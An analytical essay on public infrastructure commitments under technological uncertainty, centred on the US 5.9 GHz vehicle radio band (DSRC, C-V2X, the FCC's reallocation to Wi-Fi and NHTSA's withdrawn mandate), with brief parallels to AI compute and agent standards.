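# Public Infrastructure for AI When the Winning Design Is Unknown: From Vehicle Radio to Compute, Data Centres and Agent Standards

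## What governments commit to, and why the winning design is hard to foresee

Public infrastructure for artificial intelligence is whatever a government reserves, buys, subsidises or standardises so that AI systems can run: radio spectrum for automated cars, publicly owned supercomputers, power lines to data centres, common protocols for software. Much of it has to be put in place before anyone knows which kind of system will use it. Roads offer the longest record of what can then happen. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, reserved a band for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a radio derived from Wi-Fi that lets cars and traffic signals send each other warnings. US permission to use DSRC ends on 14 December 2026. Under the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance*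 (2025), the agency will now delete every remaining DSRC roadside radio from its owner's licence. The notice describes deployment over two decades as "extremely sparse".

Governments are now making similar commitments for AI, with far more money. They have to decide how much of a design to fix in advance when another design may win.

In AI, the designs that can win or lose are paradigms, basic approaches that determine what hardware, data and connections a system needs. In logic programming, engineers write down facts and rules, and the machine searches for conclusions that follow from them. Logic programs run best on processors that quickly match symbols and follow long chains of inference. Developers of a large neural network instead adjust billions of numerical weights until its outputs fit a body of examples. This takes AI accelerators (chips such as GPUs, which do simple arithmetic on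 many numbers at once) and a great deal of data and electricity. A data centre equipped for one paradigm is poorly suited to the other.

### Connected cars and self-reliant cars

Road transport had a similar contest. Some engineers wanted cars to rely on messages from other cars and from the roadside, while others wanted them to rely on their own sensors and software.

The connected camp's technology is vehicle-to-everything radio, or V2X, which carries short messages directly between vehicles, roadside equipment and people on foot or on bicycles. *Connected Vehicles* (2022), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes an on-board unit in each car that broadcasts the car's speed, position, acceleration and brake status, and a roadside unit on a traffic signal that can broadcast how much green time is left. If somebody brakes hard around a bend, the driver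 behind gets a warning before seeing the hazard, at distances of up to roughly 300 metres, according to officials at the US Department of Transportation (DOT).

Two radio standards can do this. DSRC is the older one, and cellular V2X (C-V2X) came out of the mobile-phone industry around 2017. C-V2X builds on the standard behind phone networks, but its direct messages do not need a phone network. Units using one standard cannot read messages from the other, so a town that equips its traffic signals with DSRC does nothing for a car with C-V2X.

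Self-reliant cars carry cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and on-board software interprets the readings. These systems now perform many of the functions planned for the 1999 band. In the Federal Register (2024), the FCC listed alerts about vehicles and other objects, lane-merging alerts and emergency braking as functions that sensors or other spectrum bands now serve. The FCC had an interest in saying so because it was defending its decision to hand most of the band to Wi-Fi, but GAO's auditors partly agree. They note that on-board sensors can replicate some V2X functions but, unlike radio, cannot detect anything outside the line of sight.

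The two designs were only partly in competition. DOT officials expected radio to work alongside the sensors of automated cars, and GAO had reported in 2017 that automated vehicles would also need significant roadway improvements before wide adoption. The difference between the designs was how much each buyer had to depend on everyone else.

That dependence is a coordination problem, in which an investment is worthwhile only if many others make a matching one. A warning between two cars needs a radio in both. If one car in ten has a radio, the chance that two cars meeting at random can warn each other is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With radios in half of all cars, it is 25%. DOT estimated that the best system-wide results would require devices in 90% of passenger vehicles and at 80% of traffic signals. Even at 90%, the chance for a random pair is 81%. A camera-based automatic brake, by contrast, helps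 its first buyer from the day of purchase.

The arithmetic overstates the case a little, because transport agencies told GAO that partial deployments had benefits, some of which reached drivers without any radio, for instance through better information about road conditions. Still, no carmaker had much to gain by going first, which is the usual argument for a government to step in.

### Five ways to commit, and how to undo them

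A government can reserve a scarce resource, require a standard, buy hardware, subsidise private building, or bring other parties together. Some of these are much easier to back out of than others.

Reservations of scarce resources, such as spectrum or land, are easy to undo in law. When the FCC settled the switch away from DSRC in *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), it cited a Supreme Court ruling that no licensee obtains a vested interest in a frequency. It also refused to pay DSRC owners for replacement equipment. Utah's transport department had argued that the companies and users who gain from the newly opened Wi-Fi spectrum should pay. Cable and Wi-Fi interests answered that DSRC licensees had made no meaningful use of the band for 20 years and that collecting such a fee would be impracticable. The reversal cost the regulator little, but the agencies that had relied on the reservation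 had to pay for replacements, and the years in which the band stood mostly idle cannot be recovered.

A regulator can rewrite a standard it requires, but the devices already in use are harder to change, and the difficulty grows with adoption. Public agencies told the FCC that procurement, testing, installation and staff training would take them at least two years, and the FCC allowed two. Utah said it could not switch off its on-board units remotely, so it planned to replace them at night to limit disruption. Hardly anyone had adopted this standard. If millions of private owners had bought the radios, the same decision would have made their units obsolete too.

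Money spent on hardware is hard to recover. Spending is irreversible when the buyer cannot get it back by reselling what it bought. For example, reselling a roadside radio does not recover the wages of the crew that installed it. Hardware that loses most of its value before it has paid for itself is a stranded asset. A DSRC roadside unit installed a few years ago may still work perfectly on 13 December 2026, but its owner will not be legally allowed to run it on 15 December. Supercomputers are less exposed in one respect, since the owner can rent out time on them for as long as people want that kind of arithmetic. However, a specialised machine, such as the logic-programming computers Japan began funding in 1982, is more exposed because few people will want it if its programming paradigm falls out of use.

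When a government subsidises infrastructure, private firms build and own it. A state that exempts a data centre's servers from sales tax can close the scheme to newcomers at any time, but it can't recover the revenue it has already given up unless the contract allows it. The state bears less of the loss if the design fails than it would as owner, but it also has less say over what the firm builds.

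Convening costs little and binds almost nobody. In February 2026 DOT asked the public for advice on research towards a national strategy for digital infrastructure in transport, and a month later DOT's *Request for Information* (2026) extended the deadline for comments. A government can abandon such a consultation and lose only staff time. Because it can do so that easily, a carmaker deciding whether to fit a radio learns very little from a request for comments.

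In practice governments combine these. For vehicle radio, the United States reserved the band, wrote DSRC into the rules for it, and spent over $800 million on related research grants. When the FCC later changed its mind about the radio, it also changed the value of equipment that other public bodies had bought. Even when an agency can reverse its own commitment, the people who relied on it may not be able to undo what they did in response.

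### Why the choice comes before the knowledge

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, named the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While people can still control a technology, they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow". The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that late control is so hard because people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it have formed.

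Collingridge's argument about harm also applies to choosing a design, where the unknown is which design will work rather than what side effects it will have. In 1999 the FCC was free to assign the band and had almost no installed equipment to protect, but it could not foresee how good cheap cameras and their software would become. The FCC's 2024 list shows that the planners had foreseen the demand quite well, since drivers did come to have emergency braking and lane-merging alerts. But they were wrong about the technology that would provide these features, which was what they had committed to.

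Vehicle radio doesn't fit the second stage of the dilemma, though. Late control turned out to be fairly easy because so few people had built their habits or businesses around DSRC. The dilemma is most severe for technologies that succeed.

Genus and Stirling criticise much of the later literature for stopping at the dilemma, because Collingridge also offered ways around it. He suggested keeping several technical options alive so that nobody depends on any single one, and choosing systems whose performance suffers little when a forecast proves wrong. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure, since small units leave more choices open. A modern AI data centre closely resembles what he warned against. Its defenders would reply that developers train the largest neural networks most cheaply on tightly connected accelerators in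 one place, so dispersing them would raise costs.

### How an early lead can become permanent

The economic counterpart of Collingridge's late stage is lock-in, where switching costs keep people using a design they would no longer choose if they were starting again. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled one way this can happen in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

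Two new technologies, A and B, compete. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order; half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer also gains from every earlier buyer of the same technology, because there are more repair shops, more software, or more people to exchange messages with. Let g be what a buyer's own preference is worth to that buyer and r the gain from each earlier adopter. Somebody who prefers B will nonetheless choose A as soon as

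n_A − n_B > g / r

where n_A and n_B count the adopters so far. From that point everyone chooses A, whatever they prefer, and the lead can only grow. If a personal preference is worth as much as ten extra adopters, a lead of eleven settles the market for good. Chance alone produces such a lead after about 120 buyers on average, in a market that may later run to millions. Nothing in the model makes the winner the better technology, and nobody watching the first few buyers could say which it would be.

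Paul David, an economic historian, gave the famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard, offices bought the machines that typists already knew, and the layout stayed in use after mechanical typewriters were replaced. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was weak, and that some of it came from tests Dvorak himself was probably involved in.

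In this model, an early public purchase can give a design the lead that tips the market. That is a reason for a government to buy early if the design is good, and a reason for caution if nobody knows whether it is. A legal monopoly gives a design no lead unless people adopt it. DSRC had the rules of its band to itself for about two decades and locked in hardly any drivers, although the reservation itself proved hard to undo.

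### Keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A highway agency that buries an empty pipe while the road is already dug up pays a little now and can decide in ten years whether to pull fibre or power cable through it, so it does not have to forecast which cable will win.

Waiting also has drawbacks, and in a coordination problem they can be severe. Carmakers who think the regulator may change the radio standard have good reason to delay installing radios, and that delay then looks like evidence that nobody wants them.

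A technology-neutral policy sets a goal or performance level without naming the technology that must meet it. For example, a rule might require new cars to stop for a pedestrian from a given speed and let the maker choose between radar and cameras. This works because each car can pass the test on its own. It fails for V2X because a car that meets every performance target using DSRC still can't exchange messages with a nearby car that uses C-V2X. GAO records that the FCC considered this and decided that letting two protocols share the remaining 30 megahertz would waste it.

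The same distinction matters for AI. A government can buy computing by the amount of useful work done and stay fairly neutral about which chip does it. It cannot be as neutral about the protocol that two companies' AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) use to exchange requests, because both agents have to use the same protocol or have something that translates between them.

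## The United States reserves a radio band for connected cars, 1999 to 2020

In a 1998 transport act, Congress told DOT to develop a national system of vehicles that could warn each other of danger, and told the FCC to consider, by 1 January 2000, how much spectrum the system would need. The D.C. Circuit's *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), which decided a later dispute over the band, recounts this history. In October 1999 the FCC gave connected vehicles 75 megahertz, compared with the 20 megahertz of a basic Wi-Fi channel. The band runs from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz and is known as the 5.9 GHz band. The FCC's original plan assigned only 20 of the 75 megahertz specifically to preventing crashes and protecting life.

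According to GAO, the FCC delayed licensing decisions for the band so that DOT and industry could write technical standards, and in 2003 it largely adopted their proposals, which became the rules for DSRC. Transport agencies say they could not use the band until 2008, nine years after it was reserved, when they reached an agreement with the satellite operators who shared it.

DOT then paid for trials, issued guidance and drew up a plan to reach nationwide use by 2040. In March 2020 it put the country's total investment in connected vehicles at more than $2.7 billion, including the roughly $800 million in federal research money. By 2022 transport agencies in 38 states held DSRC licences. Most of the investment went into traffic signals and other roadside equipment, because hardly any cars had DSRC radios.

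General Motors was the only carmaker to go beyond testing. It told GAO that it had built about 25,000 equipped Cadillacs between 2017 and 2019. At the FCC, *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* put the total much lower, at just over 15,000 cars ever equipped, only 3,000 of them sold commercially, with none on sale in November 2020. The difference hardly matters in a fleet of almost 275 million vehicles, because even with 25,000 equipped cars, the chance that two cars meeting at random could warn each other was about one in 120 million.

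### Why carmakers held back

If a share p of all cars has a radio, warnings are possible in only p² of random encounters between two cars, or 1% when one car in ten is equipped. A new buyer gains a possible warning in a share p of their own encounters, which is almost none when few cars have radios. The other driver in each of those encounters also gains a possible warning, so the buyer receives half of the protection the purchase adds.

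The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), DOT's road-safety regulator, published figures that can be used to estimate this roughly in dollars. In its *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), NHTSA expected radios in every car to save $54.7 billion to $74.0 billion a year, in 2014 dollars, across some 305 million vehicles, or roughly $180 to $240 per car. With radios in only 5% of cars, the same calculation gives each equipped owner $9 to $12 a year, while the equipment costs $249 to $351 per car.

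A car that depends on its own sensors doesn't have this problem. NHTSA's analysts showed as much when they estimated how fully automated cars might shrink the number of crashes left for radio to prevent. Let P be the share of cars that are automated and E the share of driver errors that automation eliminates. Crashes between two automated cars make up P² of the total. Crashes between an automated car and an ordinary one make up 2P(1 − P), and the analysts credited automation with half of those, since half the time the ordinary driver would be at fault. The reduction is then

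P²E + P(1 − P)E = PE

So if automation were perfect (E = 1), automating 10% of cars would prevent 10% of these crashes, while radios in 10% of cars could address only 1%. NHTSA stressed that perfect automation was a generous assumption made for illustration. In the faster of its two hypothetical scenarios, automated cars would have prevented half of these crashes by 2041, about 20 years into a radio mandate.

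### The mandate that never took effect

A legal requirement to fit radios would have dealt with the problem directly, because buyers and carmakers would not have had to guess what others would do. NHTSA gave advance notice of such a rule in 2014, released its proposal in December 2016 and formally published it on 12 January 2017. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), the agency argued that without a mandate a critical mass of equipped vehicles "would take many years to develop, if ever", and that carmakers, facing a changing economy and buyers who knew little about the technology, might weaken or drop their plans in the meantime.

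Under the proposal, new light vehicles would have had to send and receive standard messages giving their speed, heading and brake status. Carmakers could have used a radio other than DSRC only if it could exchange messages with DSRC radios. The requirement would have started two years after the final rule, covering half of new vehicles in the first year, three quarters in the second and all from the third. NHTSA did not plan to require the software that turns the messages into warnings. It expected carmakers to add the software voluntarily, since each warning function would add only about a dollar to the cost of the radio.

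Even with a mandate, the costs would have come years before the benefits. NHTSA assumed a 2021 start and two warning functions, one for cars crossing at an intersection and one for drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. It chose these because only radio could perform them well at the time.

| Year of mandate | Cars with a radio | Crashes prevented that year | Cost that year | Benefit that year |
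|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | 3.3% | 0 | $2.2–2.9 billion | $0 |
| 5 (2025) | 27.4% | 10,000–14,000 | $3.7–4.8 billion | $1.3–1.6 billion |
| 10 (2030) | 55.8% | 107,000–148,000 | $3.6–4.7 billion | $13.3–17.7 billion |
| 20 (2040) | 90.8% | 350,000–488,000 | $3.8–4.8 billion | $43.6–58.5 billion |
| 40 (2060) | 100% | 439,000–615,000 | $3.8–4.7 billion | $54.7–73.9 billion |

The crash figures roughly follow the square of the adoption rate. In year 20, both vehicles would have radios in 82% of encounters (0.908²), and the radios would prevent about 80% as many crashes as they would at full adoption. In the early years the figures fall below the square because NHTSA expected many cars to get radios before they got the warning software. No single carmaker could justify spending on this timetable, and a government could do so only if it trusted its twenty-year forecast.

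Brock and Abate criticized the mandate in a comment to NHTSA published by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. They argued that network effects alone don't prove a market failure, and that nobody can predict technology well enough to prescribe a detailed standard for many years. The Mercatus Center's *The Department of Transportation's Proposed Vehicle-to-Vehicle Technology Mandate Is Unprecedented and Hasty* made a similar case against ordering every carmaker to adopt one experimental radio. The critics had a point about prediction, since C-V2X appeared in 2017, the year NHTSA published its proposal.

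NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2023. In the Federal Register (2023) it gave two reasons, the arrival of a new radio standard and the FCC's changes to the band. It had received 492 comments. Most organisations supported a mandate, while most individual commenters worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves. The proposal had already been waiting for almost four years when the FCC made its changes in November 2020. NHTSA did not explain the delay, but it recorded that commenters generally thought it would have to revisit the mandate if the rules for the band changed. The FCC had been discussing such changes since 2013.

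### The FCC takes back 45 megahertz

In December 2019 the FCC proposed splitting the band, and it adopted the split on 18 November 2020. In its announcement, the FCC (2020) said DSRC had not been "meaningfully deployed" after more than twenty years. The order opened the lower 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices and kept the upper 30 for vehicles, where C-V2X would replace DSRC. Three commissioners approved the order and two concurred.

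The FCC explained in the Federal Register (2021) that the road industry had not put the band to the wide range of uses planners had expected, and that Wi-Fi would bring large public benefits in the lower part of it. The FCC kept 30 megahertz for vehicles because the core safety functions still needed some spectrum of their own. The lower 45 megahertz also suited Wi-Fi because it sits next to an existing Wi-Fi band. Together the two make room for one more very wide channel, which many existing Wi-Fi devices could use after only a software update.

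The FCC put the benefit at $17.2 billion for the years 2023 to 2025. It calculated this as

benefit = 8.4% × forecast Wi-Fi traffic in gigabytes × price per gigabyte

The FCC derived the 8.4% by counting channels. Wi-Fi devices commonly used two channels of 80 megahertz, and the extra spectrum would allow a third, so the FCC assumed that traffic on channels of that width would grow by half. It did the same for the other widths and weighted the results by how much traffic each width carries. For the price, it used an estimate of what American internet providers earn per gigabyte. After discounting at 7% a year, it arrived at about $6 billion for each of the three years.

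The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Counting another group of existing Wi-Fi channels lowers it to $13.6 billion. Using national revenue data for internet providers doubles it to $34.8 billion, and leaving out the 6 GHz band, which the FCC had opened to Wi-Fi earlier in 2020, raises it to at least $53.1 billion. If traffic grew by only 1%, the benefit would be $2 billion.

The FCC called its approach conservative because it left out whatever users gain beyond what they pay. But it also assumed that users would fill the new channels completely, and it valued extra traffic at an average price. Most households pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra gigabyte may earn their provider nothing. Rival estimates were larger, including a RAND study cited by supporters that valued the whole band at $82 billion to $190 billion a year. The FCC thought that was too high because RAND had assumed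 that people would buy new devices to carry all the extra traffic.

The only cost the FCC counted was the one-time expense of moving existing users into the upper 30 megahertz. Supporters of connected vehicles, citing DOT, put this at more than $500 million. The FCC thought that figure was at the high end because it included the switch to C-V2X, which it believed the market was forcing anyway. With or without that switch, the cost was below even the $2 billion estimate of the benefit. DOT's main objection was that the FCC included no cost for lost safety.

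### What the Department of Transportation said would be lost

Twelve days before the vote, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) wrote to the FCC's chairman asking him to pause. It argued that 30 megahertz was too little, and that interference from Wi-Fi in neighboring frequencies might leave vehicles with much less, "or perhaps none at all". It also argued that the FCC had chosen C-V2X on too little evidence, before either agency had tested it in difficult real traffic, and had estimated the benefits to Wi-Fi but not the harm to road safety. An earlier letter put the direct cost of American crashes at about $300 billion a year, and the total at over $800 billion counting lost lives and quality of life.

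The FCC replied that the total cost of crashes has little bearing on this decision unless radio in the full 75 megahertz would prevent all of them. That is a fair objection, and it applies in part to DOT's best-known claim, reported by GAO, that connected vehicles could help avert about 80% of crashes in which the driver is not impaired. NHTSA's estimate was far lower. It found that, at full adoption, two warning functions would prevent 13% to 18% of crashes between light vehicles and save between 987 and 1,366 lives a year, or 3% to 4% of the 32,995 road deaths in 2013. DOT replied that NHTSA had deliberately counted only those two functions and left out messages to pedestrians and from the roadside. Even so, the 80% figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of crashes that warnings might address, and nobody had shown that deployed radios would come close to it.

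The disagreement over costs depends on how much of the safety benefit the smaller band destroys. By NHTSA's figures, the tenth year of a mandate would have been worth about as much as all three years of extra Wi-Fi. The FCC's decision removes none of that benefit if crash warnings fit comfortably in 30 megahertz, but it could remove all of it if interference makes the radios unreliable or carmakers stop trusting the band.

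The evidence on capacity mostly favours the FCC. NHTSA had designed its mandate around a single 10-megahertz channel. After the decision, a working group at ITS America, the trade association for transport technology, listed what would still fit in 30 megahertz. The list included warnings of a stopped car ahead but not the left-turn warning, one of the two functions in NHTSA's estimate. If the working group was right, the FCC had left room for a warning that radar already provides but not for one that needs radio. But NHTSA had expected the left-turn warning to work from basic messages on its single channel. ITS America had also opposed the split, and it sued the FCC about four months after the list came out.

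DOT had a stronger case on interference because, in laboratory tests that included work by a consortium of carmakers, Wi-Fi devices in the lower band had disrupted vehicle radios in the upper one. The FCC relied on power limits and an indoor-only rule to prevent this. GAO did not assess either agency's economics.

### *ITS America v. FCC*

ITS America and the association of state highway officials asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to restore the lost 45 megahertz but keep the switch to C-V2X. An amateur radio group wanted the whole order struck down. On 12 August 2022 a three-judge panel ruled for the FCC on every point.

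The challengers mainly argued that the 1998 act had limited the FCC's power over this band. The judges held that Congress had only required the FCC to consider the needs of connected vehicles and consult DOT, which the FCC had done. The amateur radio group's version of the argument would have given DOT a veto, and the judges thought it "far-fetched" that Congress would have created one so indirectly.

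The judges also found that the FCC had adequately explained why 30 megahertz was enough. That was more than the original plan had assigned to traffic safety, and DOT's own 2017 analysis suggested that applications needing only 10 megahertz might eliminate a large proportion of crashes. Future uses that might need more were too uncertain to protect. In a last offer, carmakers had promised to deploy five million radios in five years if the FCC kept the full 75 megahertz for vehicles. The judges said the FCC had no duty to address this promise, because it did not rebut the FCC's point that vehicles would never need the entire band. Finally, they found that the order had not revoked anyone's licence, since a licence survives as long as its holder can provide essentially the same services, even with new equipment.

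The FCC's win is weaker evidence that it was right than it may seem, because judges uphold the agency's technical decisions if they have "even a modicum of reasoned analysis" behind them and the evidence against them isn't highly persuasive. DOT's objections also no longer had official backing, because the Justice Department had joined the FCC's defence on behalf of the whole executive branch. The judges did say that the FCC could not have reserved the band on 31 December 1999 and arbitrarily taken it back the next day. But twenty years of little use and growing demand for Wi-Fi gave it good reasons to change course.

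### Why the band stayed nearly empty

In the *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Statement on 5.9 GHz Band Decision by the D.C. Circuit* (2022), the FCC's chairwoman welcomed the ruling and said that connected and autonomous vehicles had "largely moved beyond" DSRC to newer alternatives chosen by the market. If she meant cameras and radar, the arithmetic supports her, because they help their first buyer. It does not show that DSRC was the wrong radio. C-V2X may well have better range, as the FCC believed, but it covers p² of encounters just as DSRC does. A close relative of DSRC was also good enough for Volkswagen to fit in over two million cars in Europe by 2022. O'Rielly voted for the order but regretted that it named a technology at all. "History is repeating itself," he wrote, since nobody could know what would be available in two, five or ten years.

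The lack of a mandate explains more. General Motors announced its DSRC-equipped Cadillacs only after NHTSA's 2014 notice, which suggests that the prospect of a rule could persuade a carmaker when the reserved band alone had not. However, a mandate would have given drivers a working network while leaving the country little chance of replacing it with a better one. On NHTSA's timetable, about 68 million cars would have had DSRC radios by 2025, and the FCC could hardly have switched standards then without disabling all of those radios.

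Another complaint is that the FCC reserved too much spectrum, for too long, without requiring anything in return. Carmakers had no deadline for fitting radios. The consumer group Public Knowledge praised the court for letting the FCC "stop bankrolling the auto industry's speculation". The FCC's central estimate was that each further year of delay in the early 2020s would have cost about $6 billion in lost Wi-Fi benefits, or less than $1 billion on its most pessimistic assumption. Wireless internet providers also wanted the spectrum. Between March 2020 and July 2021, the FCC gave 155 of them temporary permission to use the lower 45 megahertz while households were stuck at home. DOT itself acknowledged a "significant opportunity cost" from leaving the band underused.

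That figure can't be multiplied by twenty years, because far fewer people depended on Wi-Fi in 1999. The loss was probably small at first and grew with Wi-Fi traffic. The FCC could have avoided much of it by reserving 30 megahertz from the start, or by setting a date to review the other 45. But a smaller reservation would not have put radios in cars. Even if all five million of the carmakers' radios had gone into cars, less than 2% of the fleet would have had one, and both cars would have had one in about one encounter in 3,000.

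DOT officials blame the FCC for the shortage of cars with DSRC, saying that carmakers lost confidence in 2013, when the FCC asked for comments on letting Wi-Fi share the band. General Motors told GAO that it had stopped making equipped cars because of uncertainty over the spectrum, and Toyota gave a similar reason when it paused its plans in April 2019. Both companies had an interest in saying so while they were lobbying to keep the band, but their decisions fit the explanation. The FCC replied that C-V2X had developed quickly without any spectrum of its own. The industry was also divided. Its plan was to give C-V2X part of the band beside DSRC, choose between them after five years and phase out the loser over another ten. Uncertainty about the spectrum can explain why carmakers stopped in 2019, but not why none of them had put a DSRC car on sale before 2013.

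## The switch to cellular vehicle radio, 2020 to 2026

In November 2020 the FCC split the band and chose C-V2X as the only radio for the 30 megahertz that vehicles kept, but it did not finish the technical rules for C-V2X until November 2024. For most of those four years, road agencies could still install the older radio that the FCC had decided to abolish, but they needed special permission to install C-V2X.

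### How the two radios work

In both systems each car broadcasts its message roughly ten times a second. The systems differ in how they keep cars from transmitting over one another.

DSRC radios take turns as Wi-Fi devices do. Each radio listens to the channel before transmitting. If the channel is quiet, it transmits at once. If another radio is transmitting, it waits for the channel to clear, then waits a short random time and tries again. The radios need no common clock, and when only a few are nearby their messages go out almost immediately. When many are nearby, two radios sometimes transmit at the same moment. Two cars on opposite sides of a building may also fail to detect each other and transmit together, so that a third car in range of both receives neither message.

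C-V2X radios take their timing from navigation satellites. They divide the channel into slots one millisecond long, and divide each slot by frequency. Each radio monitors which parts of this grid nearby radios have been using, picks one of the quietest at random and keeps it for its next several messages so that the others can avoid it. But a radio cannot receive while it is transmitting. At ten messages a second there are 100 slots between one message and the next, so two nearby cars will use the same slot about 1% of the time. Neither receives the other's messages until one of them moves to a new slot.

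DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot read each other's messages because their signals are built differently. A symbol, the basic unit of the signal, lasts 8 microseconds in DSRC and about 71 in C-V2X, and the two use different error-correcting codes. A DSRC receiver therefore picks up a C-V2X message as noise. Utah's transport department, UDOT (2021), told the FCC that either radio can carry the same standard messages, such as the timing of a traffic signal, but that its engineers would have to change the software that prepares and sends them.

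The DOT tested both radios on closed courses. NHTSA's report to Congress, *Research on Connected Vehicle Technology*, says they performed similarly in nominal conditions, meaning a small number of vehicles with no obstructions between them and no interference. Both achieved the ten messages a second that crash warnings need. These are the easiest conditions for a radio and would not reveal a difference in range. Early results with crowded channels and interference were also similar, although NHTSA wanted further tests with real warning applications. This evidence suggests that the FCC replaced DSRC with a radio that works about as well.

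The same tests found limits that matter more than the difference between the radios. C-V2X performance dropped when 250 devices were within 300 metres of each other. With more devices than that, the radios have to send messages less often, so warnings may come late. Few cars have radios, so this is a distant problem, but NHTSA concluded that 30 megahertz might not be enough for dense city streets if pedestrians and cyclists also carried devices.

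Wi-Fi interference could cause trouble much sooner. In tests, a mobile hotspot in a nearby vehicle, using the Wi-Fi channels just above and below the vehicle band, cut the radios' range around obstructions to well under 250 metres, and in some cases to about 25. A car at 25 miles an hour covers 25 metres in just over two seconds, leaving the driver little time to react. The FCC's indoor-only rule should keep hotspots in cars off the lower channels, but it does not apply to the upper ones. DOT had warned of this kind of interference before the 2020 vote, and the tests support that warning.

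### Four years of waivers and rule-making

The FCC ordered all vehicle radios out of the lower 45 megahertz by 5 July 2022 and gave licensees 15 more days to confirm that they had left. Of the 124 licensees in its database in February 2025, 82 had missed the confirmation deadline, and their licences had ended automatically. The FCC thought many of the 82 had probably either had no registered radio in that part of the band or left it without filing the confirmation. It reinstated those that had left on time and gave them until May 2025 to file.

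Agencies that wanted to use C-V2X before the final rules needed a waiver. The first applicants asked for one in December 2021, and the FCC granted their request in April 2023 (FCC, 2023). By April 2024 it had granted 50, according to ITS America's *Future of V2X in 5.9 GHz Report* (2024). Each recipient had to promise that its equipment would comply with the final rules, which had not yet been issued. That was a real risk for a public agency, but it turned out well. 5GAA, the industry group behind C-V2X, confirms in its *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025) that owners can keep using equipment approved under the waivers.

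The FCC adopted the final rules on 20 November 2024. It accepted the limits on stray emissions that 5GAA had recommended, over the objection of the cable industry, which feared interference with its Wi-Fi. It also gave DSRC two more years, starting on 13 December 2024, when the Federal Register published the rules. The rules took effect on 11 February 2025, after which nobody could register a new DSRC roadside unit. A group of parts suppliers had suggested reserving 10 megahertz for DSRC during the transition, but the FCC did not want agencies to modify their equipment for a temporary arrangement.

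The FCC was more lenient about radios already in cars. It did not require owners to switch them off by the deadline, because it expected few to remain in use and there would soon be no DSRC roadside units for them to communicate with. Drivers of the Cadillacs that General Motors equipped with DSRC can therefore ignore the deadline.

Permission to use DSRC is due to end on 14 December 2026, and as of early December there is no sign of an extension. The FCC's next meeting is three days after the deadline, and its agenda, listed in Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)*, has no item on DSRC. Some agencies were still converting this year. California's transport department, Caltrans (2025), said the existing hardware at its connected-vehicle testbed was obsolete and was hard to replace because engineers have to connect the new radios to existing traffic signal controllers. Caltrans (2026)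 was still checking its applications as it converted roadside units from DSRC to C-V2X.

Utah estimated in 2021 that procurement, testing and installation would take about 25 months, and probably 30 with the search for funding. It still accepted the two-year limit, assuming that agencies would start before the FCC issued its order, which meant spending money on the basis of a proposal.

### Who should pay for the new radios

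Utah made the most detailed claim for compensation. In 2021 it had DSRC at 131 traffic signals and in 102 fleet vehicles, mainly so that late buses and snow ploughs could get a green light. It expected replacement to cost the following.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Planning and management | $82,400 |
| Procurement and testing | $91,800 |
| 131 roadside units and 102 on-board units | $878,500 |
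| Software changes and testing | $70,200 |
| Installation and checks | $389,100 |
| Total | $1,512,000 |

That is about two thirds of the $2.3 million Utah had spent on DSRC since 2015. It leaves out $52,640 for moving the old radios to a different channel in the meantime, as well as the wiring, power supplies, mounting hardware and vehicle antennas, which Utah could reuse. The National Academies advised state agencies to emphasise such "no-regret" elements, including modern signal controllers, data networks and security, because they are useful with either radio. Utah had also installed units containing both radios at 69 more signals, so that a change in the rules would not force it to replace them.

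Utah argued that it had reasonably expected to keep its licences, that the change brought it no benefit, and that those who gained the Wi-Fi spectrum should pay. It pointed to the 1990s, when the FCC moved microwave users out of a band to make room for a new generation of mobile phones, and a third party collected fees from equipment manufacturers to cover the cost of the move. Utah also wanted another source of money because its federal grants paid only for expansion, not for replacing equipment that still worked.

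The association of wireless internet providers opposed reimbursement, saying that in the cases Utah and others cited, the FCC had never made unlicensed users pay. Its members had a direct stake because Utah wanted both them and equipment manufacturers to pay fees. Two consumer groups objected to reimbursing anyone for investing in a failed technology. The FCC sided with the opponents. By law, a licensee has no vested interest in a frequency, and the FCC may change a licence in the public interest without compensating the licensee. The FCC also said that the long notice let agencies fit the purchases into their normal budgets.

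The FCC's most convincing reason is that a fee was impractical. In the 1990s the phones were new products, so a manufacturer could pay the fee when it sold one. But many of the Wi-Fi devices that could use the 5.9 GHz channels were already in people's homes and needed only a software update, so a fee on new devices would have missed them. Congress or DOT would have been a more sensible source of the money than buyers of Wi-Fi routers.

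DOT and the FCC also disagreed about what the switch would cost nationally. DOT's *Taxpayer Investments and the Safety Band* put the cost to states and cities at $550 million or more, on top of over $1 billion of public money already invested. The FCC thought even $500 million was probably too high. Utah's figures support the FCC, because $550 million would pay for more than 360 conversions the size of Utah's and the FCC had only 124 licensees. DOT weakened its case by claiming on the same page that the country stood to lose $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year in benefits, when US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020.

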